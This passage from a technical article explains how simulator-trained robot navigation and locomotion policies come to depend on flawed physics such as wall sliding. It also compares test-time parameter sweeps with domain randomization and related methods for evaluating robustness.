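Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, recorded such contacts for six frozen policies that follow written directions, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table". They ran the same 1,839 episodes with sliding on and off. Turning sliding off lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points and changed the ranking. OmniNav had the highest success rate with sliding, 67.5%, but fell to 31.4% without it, while ETP-R1 fell only from 64.6% to 50.5%.

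With sliding on, 38.5% to 56.8% of each policy's successes included contact with an obstacle. Depending on the policy, 44% to 91% of these successes became failures when sliding was off, compared with 11% to 42% of the successes without contact. The successes without contact serve as a control, because turning sliding off has no effect unless the robot touches something. An exact replay of them would have succeeded again, so the reruns must have differed in other ways too, perhaps through random choices by the policy. Only the additional failures among the successes with contact are therefore evidence of dependence on sliding.

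Pham and colleagues then added an escape routine to five of the policies, without retraining them. The routine blocks a forward step if a depth camera shows an obstacle or if the same step has failed before, and it turns the robot toward a clear path. It recovered 49% to 81% of the success the policies lost when sliding was disabled. For four of the five policies, at least 93% of the gain came from episodes in which the robot had previously got stuck. Much of the loss came from the policies lacking a way to get away from a wall, which they rarely need while they can slide.

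### Useful skills learned under false physics

When tested without sliding, the small network scored 54.6% if it had trained with sliding and 31.7% if it had trained without it. Monaci and colleagues suggest that a network that can't slide keeps getting stuck early in training and seldom reaches the goal, so it gets little practice at comparing the goal photograph with nearby views.

They tested this by transferring parts of the network. They took the image-comparison part from the network trained with sliding, started the rest from scratch and trained both without sliding. The success rate was 38.5%, still above 31.7%. Freezing the image-comparison part gave only 26.4%, so it needed further training to be useful. Transferring only the part that chooses actions gave at most 6.1%. They also added a small network to estimate the position of the goal photograph from the image-comparison part's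 output. The estimate was within 2 metres and 20 degrees in 41.6% of cases when the image-comparison part had been trained with sliding, and in 31.9% when it had been trained without. DEBiT could already estimate this position before it learned to navigate, which would explain why training with sliding gave it no advantage once sliding was off.

The winners of a 2022 navigation competition that prohibited sliding deliberately trained their policy with sliding on. In *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition (CVPR 2022)*, An, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that the policy succeeded in 52.0% of episodes with sliding and 20.9% without it. Adding an escape routine that tries several directions when the robot is stuck raised success without sliding to 48.6%. A policy trained without sliding reached only 45.0% with the same routine, so the team competed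 with the one trained with sliding. If 48.6% is the reference, the task term is only 3.4 points of the 31.1-point drop. Discarding the policy after the two-point sweep would have been a mistake, because it navigated well and lacked only a way to get unstuck.

### Dependence without training

A policy can depend on sliding without having learned to exploit it. *End-to-End Navigation with Vision-Language Models* (Goetting, Singh and Loquercio, 2024) describes a robot in Habitat steered by Gemini Flash, a general-purpose AI model from Google. At each step the model chose among arrows drawn on the camera image. It had no navigation training, so it could not have learned to slide from a reward. Yet its success rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when sliding was turned off, a larger relative drop than either policy had in the image-goal study. Goetting and colleagues explain that their method ignores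 the robot's exact size and shape when it proposes paths, and has no action for backing out after a collision.

The sweep therefore measures how much a score depends on false physics, but it can't show how the dependence arose. The cause makes little difference in deployment, since the robot gets stuck either way, but it matters more when choosing a fix. Retraining without sliding improved the small network, but a model that never trained in Habitat hasn't learned to rely on sliding, so better obstacle avoidance or an escape routine would be the more obvious fix.

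Researchers have known about the problem for years, and *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) switched sliding off for a later Habitat competition. But sliding is still on by default, and Pham and colleagues found only three papers that report standard results on following directions in Habitat and state which setting they used. *InJePA* (2026), a navigation method, states that it uses sliding, so readers know that its success rate may be lower on a robot that stops at walls.

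## How test-time sweeps differ from domain randomization in training

An evaluator who turns sliding off changes the simulator after training. Many engineers also change it during training, using domain randomization. The simulator draws new parameter values for every training episode, and the policy has to do well across all of them. Engineers hope that the real robot, whose exact parameters are unknown, will then behave like one more draw. Both methods run a policy at many values of friction or mass, but training a policy with randomization does not establish that it would pass a sweep.

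### An average in training, a curve in testing

Call the distribution of simulator settings ν (nu). Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average return over that distribution:

π_DR = the policy π that maximizes E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from ν

Domain randomization varies the physical parameters while training a new policy. A test-time sweep keeps an existing policy π fixed and records its performance J(π, ξ) at each parameter setting ξ, which gives a curve of performance against the parameters.

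A policy can have a high average return across parameter values and still fail at one of them. Suppose training draws friction equally often from five values. A policy that earns 2,000 at each value has the same average as one that earns 2,500 at four and nothing at the fifth. The training objective scores the two policies equally, but a sweep over the same five values reveals the difference because it measures the return at each value separately.

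Domain randomization and test-time sweeps can use the same friction values, but a sweep result means something different when training already covered the value. If a walker trained on friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.1, testing it at 0.6 shows whether it learned to walk under its training conditions, while testing it at 0.3 shows whether that skill extends beyond them. Passing at 0.6 is weak evidence against an exploit, because training reinforced whatever earned reward there, including behaviour that relies on errors in the simulated physics.

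### Early results on a real robot arm

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used randomization in simulation to train a policy for a real robot arm, which had to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a target on a table. They calibrated the simulator very little and randomized 95 parameters instead. Link masses ranged from 0.25 to 4 times their defaults, and puck friction ranged from 0.1 to 5. The time between actions was 40 milliseconds plus a random amount, whose average varied between episodes from 1 to 8 milliseconds.

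A policy without memory, trained with fixed simulator parameters, failed all 10 trials on the real arm. After training with randomized parameters, the same kind of network succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. Peng and colleagues then retrained the network with memory several times, leaving out a single kind of randomization each time.

| Training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
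|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 89% | 28 |
| Link masses fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The effect of timing is clear even with so few trials, because the 95% intervals for 29% (about 13% to 53%) and 89% (about 73% to 96%) do not overlap. The effect of link mass is less certain because its interval reaches 80%.

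This kind of experiment, called an ablation, shows which parameters had to vary during training. It takes a lot of computation, because every row needs a new policy, and each policy took about 100 million simulated samples to train. A sweep of the fully randomized policy needs no training, but it shows only where that one policy works. Neither experiment shows why the policy trained at fixed values failed. Peng and colleagues mention that learned policies tend to exploit quirks of a simulator, but a policy that was brittle without exploiting any quirks would also have failed on the real arm.

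### Simulation optimization bias

Randomized training can still overestimate a policy, because it sees only a limited sample of settings. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* gives a definition of this error, the simulation optimization bias. If Ĵₙ(π) is the average return of policy π over n sampled settings, the bias is

b = E[ max over π of Ĵₙ(π) ] − max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ]

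The first term is the return estimated during training, averaged over possible samples. The second is the highest average return that any single policy can achieve over the whole distribution. The bias is never negative.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and three policies.

| Policy | World A | World B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Specialist for B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
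| Generalist | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If training samples a single world, it selects that world's specialist, with an estimated return of 10. The best achievable average is 7, so the bias is 3. The specialist actually averages 5, and this shortfall of 2 from the best is the optimality gap, as the study defines it. Sampling more worlds makes it less likely that one world dominates the sample, so the bias falls to 1.5 with two samples, 0.75 with three and about 0.13 with ten.

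Nobody can compute the bias directly for a real training run. The study's method, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), estimates the optimality gap instead and uses it to decide when to stop:

1. Draw a set of simulator settings and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets. For each one, start from the candidate and continue training to get a reference policy.
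3. Run the candidate and each reference policy at the reference policy's own settings, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record how far the candidate falls behind.
4. Where the candidate does better, which can happen because training is imperfect, look for a stronger reference policy. If there is none, count the difference as zero.
5. Estimate an upper limit for the average difference by resampling the recorded differences many times.
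6. Stop if this limit is below a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise train a new candidate on more settings.

The estimate errs toward overstating the gap, because each reference policy was trained at the settings used for the comparison and the candidate was not. In the example, the specialist for A matches a reference policy trained in A and trails one trained in B by 10, for an average gap of 5. The true gap is 2, so the excess is again 3, which is the simulation optimization bias.

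Getting this information takes a lot of computation. If a test compares each candidate with ten reference policies, each trained on as many settings as the candidate, only one eleventh of the simulated data is used to train the policy that the robot will use.

The researchers tested SPOTA on two real machines, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained at fixed parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained on randomized values mostly succeeded. In one-parameter sweeps with 360 runs per value, the fixed-value policies also lost performance sooner than the randomized ones when ball mass, viscous friction or action delay changed. The researchers suggest friction as one explanation for the failures with the ball, but they didn't test this because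 it would have required training policies at many friction values.

However, SPOTA cannot detect every exploit. Suppose a fourth policy uses a simulator error to earn 12 in both worlds. The best return in training is then 12 whichever world is sampled, and the best average in the simulator is also 12, so both the bias and the gap are zero. On a real robot, where the error doesn't exist, the policy might earn nothing. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate assumes the real world lies within the distribution of simulators.

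### Ranges that grow during training

Choosing randomization ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error, so automatic domain randomization adjusts them during training. Each parameter's range starts as a single value, often one measured on the real robot. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to the lower or upper limit of its range, draws the others from their current ranges, and scores the policy. Once it has enough scores for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves the limit outward by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the limit back inward. The policy therefore faces harder conditions only once it can handle easier ones. The method is best known for a robot hand that trained in simulation and then solved a real Rubik's Cube.

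The checks at the limits resemble a small sweep, except that the policy keeps learning between them and each result changes what it practises next. The final ranges are not tolerance bands. The program checks only the outer limits, so like the search in DrEureka, it can include values in the middle where the policy fails. An engineer can turn the procedure into a test by freezing the policy and letting the limits settle. Because the other parameters vary at random during the checks, this test would also catch some interactions that a one-at-a-time sweep misses.

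An exploit that works at every friction value would pass every check, so the friction range would keep growing. Engineers can use this growth as a warning sign with almost no extra work. If the lower limit for friction approaches zero and the walker still reaches its usual speed, the policy must be relying on something other than friction.

### Does randomization remove exploits?

Randomization works well against exploits that need one particular value. Suppose a walker gets a false push from the floor when friction is within 3% of 0.8. With the push it earns 3,000, and without it the same gait earns 500. A valid gait earns 2,000 everywhere. Training at exactly 0.8 favors the exploit. If friction instead varies evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, the push works in only 12% of episodes, and the exploiting gait averages

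0.12 × 3,000 + 0.88 × 500 = 800

The valid gait now wins easily, without anyone having to know that the false push exists.

Memory weakens this protection, because a policy that adapts during an episode can switch between the push and the valid gait. Switching would earn an average of 2,120 here. The theory of randomization assumes that policies can adapt this way. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) studied the best possible policy with memory, trained over a set of simulators. They proved that its shortfall in the real world over H steps, compared with the best policy for that world, grows roughly as the square root of H, so the average loss per step shrinks over a long run. If there are finitely many simulators and they differ clearly enough, the shortfall grows only as the cube of the logarithm of H.

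The proof assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited average time, which isn't true of a robot that can't get up after a fall. It also assumes that one of the simulators matches the real world exactly. If every simulator in the set contains the same false push, this second assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, explain why some errors are out of reach. They rewrite the equation of motion so that all randomization appears as one extra torque. In the notation used earlier, with the subscript 0 for nominal values, it becomes

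M₀·a + c₀ = τ + f₀ + Δ(s, ξ)

where s is the state of the robot and Δ is the effect of moving the parameters away from their nominal values. The engine's formulas limit which functions Δ can be. If the simulator has no term for springy joints, no choice of mass, friction or damping will produce one. The same reasoning applies to exploits. A false push that comes from f₀, and that no randomized parameter alters, is present in every training episode at full strength.

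To test this limit, Cha and colleagues compared three ways of training a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. One used ordinary randomization of friction, masses, damping and similar parameters. Another added random forces. Their own method added torques from a small neural network that received new random weights in each episode, so the disturbance could depend on the robot's state in ways that no simulator parameter allows. They trained the policies in one engine and ran them in MuJoCo with a command to walk at 0.8 metres per second. The table gives the average speed in metres per second.

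| Training | Nominal | Joint damping and friction at their training maximum | Springs added to the joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized parameters | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random forces | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Random neural networks | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

With the springs, the policies trained on randomized parameters stopped walking. The springs pulled each joint toward its starting position with 250 newton-metres per radian, so a joint that had turned by 0.4 radians had to overcome 100 newton-metres. This made walking much harder, but the last row shows that it was still possible.

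The collapse looks like ordinary brittleness rather than an exploit. On the real robot, policies from all three methods followed commands about equally well on a laboratory floor, so the gait learned with randomized parameters doesn't depend on false physics. But on a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, the policies trained with randomized parameters fell in every run, while the ones trained with random networks all kept walking.

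Testing the policy outside its training ranges had a much smaller effect than adding new physics. When Cha and colleagues widened the ranges by 10%, the success rate of the policy trained on randomized parameters fell from 94.1% to 89.5%. A sweep that stays near the training ranges could therefore make a policy look safer than it is.

An evaluator could also test a frozen policy with random networks, gradually increasing their torque limit and plotting the policy's performance against it. The resulting profile would cover errors that no single parameter represents, as long as the policy hadn't trained with such networks.

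### Robust methods under larger changes

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of robust training methods. It covers 273 perturbation configurations, each a specified change or combination of changes, such as gravity at 0.8 times its default. The main comparison tests 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones on 220 of these configurations, with five training seeds per method and 20 episodes per configuration. The robust methods include domain randomization, training against an adversary, and several methods that learn from recorded data.

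Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert. The robust methods led the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the smallest changes and 5.1 points at the largest, where both groups scored considerably lower. The lead may have shrunk partly because there is less room for a difference when every policy does badly.

Most of these tests fell outside the training range of the soft actor-critic version trained with domain randomization. On three of the walking and running robots, it trained with gravity, body shape and motor gearing between 0.9 and 1.1 times their defaults. The mildest tests used 0.9 and 1.1, the edges of that range, and the others went as far as 0.6 and 1.4. In a separate comparison, it also did best under added latency, which its training hadn't varied. Training on one kind of change can apparently help with another, so a policy that passes outside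 its training range hasn't necessarily found an exploit.

Chen and colleagues also tested the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, just beyond the ranges they used for randomized training.

| Parameter | Training range | Test value |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Link mass, relative to default | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Forward shift of the centre of mass | −10 to 10 cm | 15 cm |
| Torque noise, relative to the torque limit | 10% | 20% |
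| Action delay | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

They report the average over these five conditions but no separate score for a friction coefficient of 0.1. A poor score at that value might only mean that the floor is nearly as slippery as ice, since friction would limit sustained acceleration to 0.98 m/s².

Another of their tests shows that a policy can succeed outside its training ranges while straining the robot too much. A robot arm had to open a drawer under 14 conditions beyond those ranges, including drawer damping at one quarter and twice the default. The policy trained with ordinary randomization succeeded 99.6% of the time but exceeded the allowed strain against joint limits in every episode, so its success rate is little evidence that a real arm could survive the same movements. A method that also penalized this strain had the same success rate and stayed within the allowed amount in 84%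 of episodes.

Scores fell the most when changes were combined. In one task, a simulated arm pushes an object under changes modeled on the 2017 puck experiment, but with wider ranges. Link masses vary from 0.03 to 32 times their defaults, instead of from 0.25 to 4 times. With all the changes active, the two strongest methods scored less than half of their nominal results. An arm with links 32 times as heavy may be unable to do the task at all, so part of this drop probably isn't due to the policies.

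### Keeping some parameters and ranges out of training

A sweep is most informative when nobody has used its results to shape the policy. Picking the best of many policies by their sweep results is the simplest way to lose this advantage. Suppose 20 policies all have a true success rate of 80%, and an engineer runs each for 100 episodes at a changed friction. The best of them will score about 87% by luck alone. Running that policy again on fresh seeds corrects this overestimate.

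Repeating a sweep with fresh seeds doesn't help if engineers have retrained the policy on the settings where it failed. Suppose a walker fails when the evaluator halves the time step, and the engineers respond by training with both time steps. Training might produce a valid gait, or one that exploits another false push that works at both. Repeating the same sweep can't distinguish these outcomes, because the policy has trained at every value in it. Running the walker at a quarter of the original time step would be a new test.

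Evaluators can keep a test informative by excluding some parameter settings from training. How much they learn from a pass depends on how far those settings are from the training conditions.

| Settings held back | Example | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from the training ranges | SPOTA's comparison with reference policies | The policy isn't specialized to the settings it sampled |
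| Part of a parameter's range | Friction of 0.1 after training on 0.2 to 1.1 | The behavior extends beyond the values it practised |
| A whole parameter | Joint springs, or the time step | The behavior doesn't depend on that part of the simulated physics |

Holding back a whole parameter from randomization in training gives the strongest evidence, but it can leave the policy unprepared for variation in that parameter on the real robot. If a physical parameter matters as much as the time between actions did for the puck-pushing arm, it is better to train on most of its plausible range and reserve only the ends for testing. Numerical settings, such as the simulator's time step and number of solver iterations, are good candidates for holding back completely because the real robot has no equivalent.

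An evaluator could organize this as follows:

1. Before training starts, write down which ranges and parameters are reserved.
2. Use a separate set of changed values for comparing policies and tuning the training.
3. Run the reserved settings once, on the final policy.
4. If the result leads to retraining, treat those settings as part of the training and reserve new ones.

The last step also applies when engineers train a final version on the full range, including the reserved parts. That version is a new policy and may rely on a different exploit, so the earlier result doesn't carry over. Public benchmarks have a similar problem. *RobustRLlib* uses the same published grid for all methods, which makes the comparison fair, but future researchers can tune their methods to that grid.

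### When realistic parameters get in the way of learning

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that training in the most realistic simulator available can make learning harder, especially for large humanoids, even though a more realistic simulator has fewer errors to exploit. It also says that too much domain randomization makes policies overly cautious.

The main example concerns motor control. Early in training, a policy tries random target angles for its joints, and a controller multiplies the error in each angle by a gain to get a torque. A bigger robot needs higher gains to hold itself up against gravity. If every dimension of a robot grows by a factor c, its mass grows by c³ and its limbs by c, so the gain has to grow by about c⁴, but the maximum torque of its motors grows only by about c³. In a robot twice as large, the same random change in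 angle therefore takes twice the share of the available torque. The motors spend much of their time at their limits, and the policy learns slowly. With lower gains the policy learns faster, but it doesn't transfer to the real robot.

Morgenstein and colleagues propose using two simulators. The first is deliberately unrealistic, with low gains and no latency, joint friction or torque limits. While a policy learns to walk there, a separate network learns to predict the robot's next pose. Engineers then train a new policy in the second simulator, which is carefully matched to the real robot, and reward the policy for following the predicted poses. Only the movement carries over from the first simulator, and the new policy has to produce it with realistic forces.

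The researchers used this procedure for Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo, and ran the resulting policy on the real robot without further training. This shows that the approach can work, but they report no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained only in the realistic simulator. The idea is plausible because the navigation robots learned useful skills while sliding along walls.

When training uses two simulators, the second policy needs the full set of tests, with the realistic simulator as its nominal setting. The first policy trained without latency or torque limits and will probably fail at realistic values, but it never has to run on a robot. The second policy could still inherit an exploit by imitating the first, for example by copying a stride that was possible only because the first simulator produced an unphysical push. If the realistic simulator lacks that push, the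 second policy can't reproduce the stride and will lose some of its imitation reward. If both simulators share the error, the exploit can survive both stages of training, and the best way to look for it would be to change a setting that neither stage varied.
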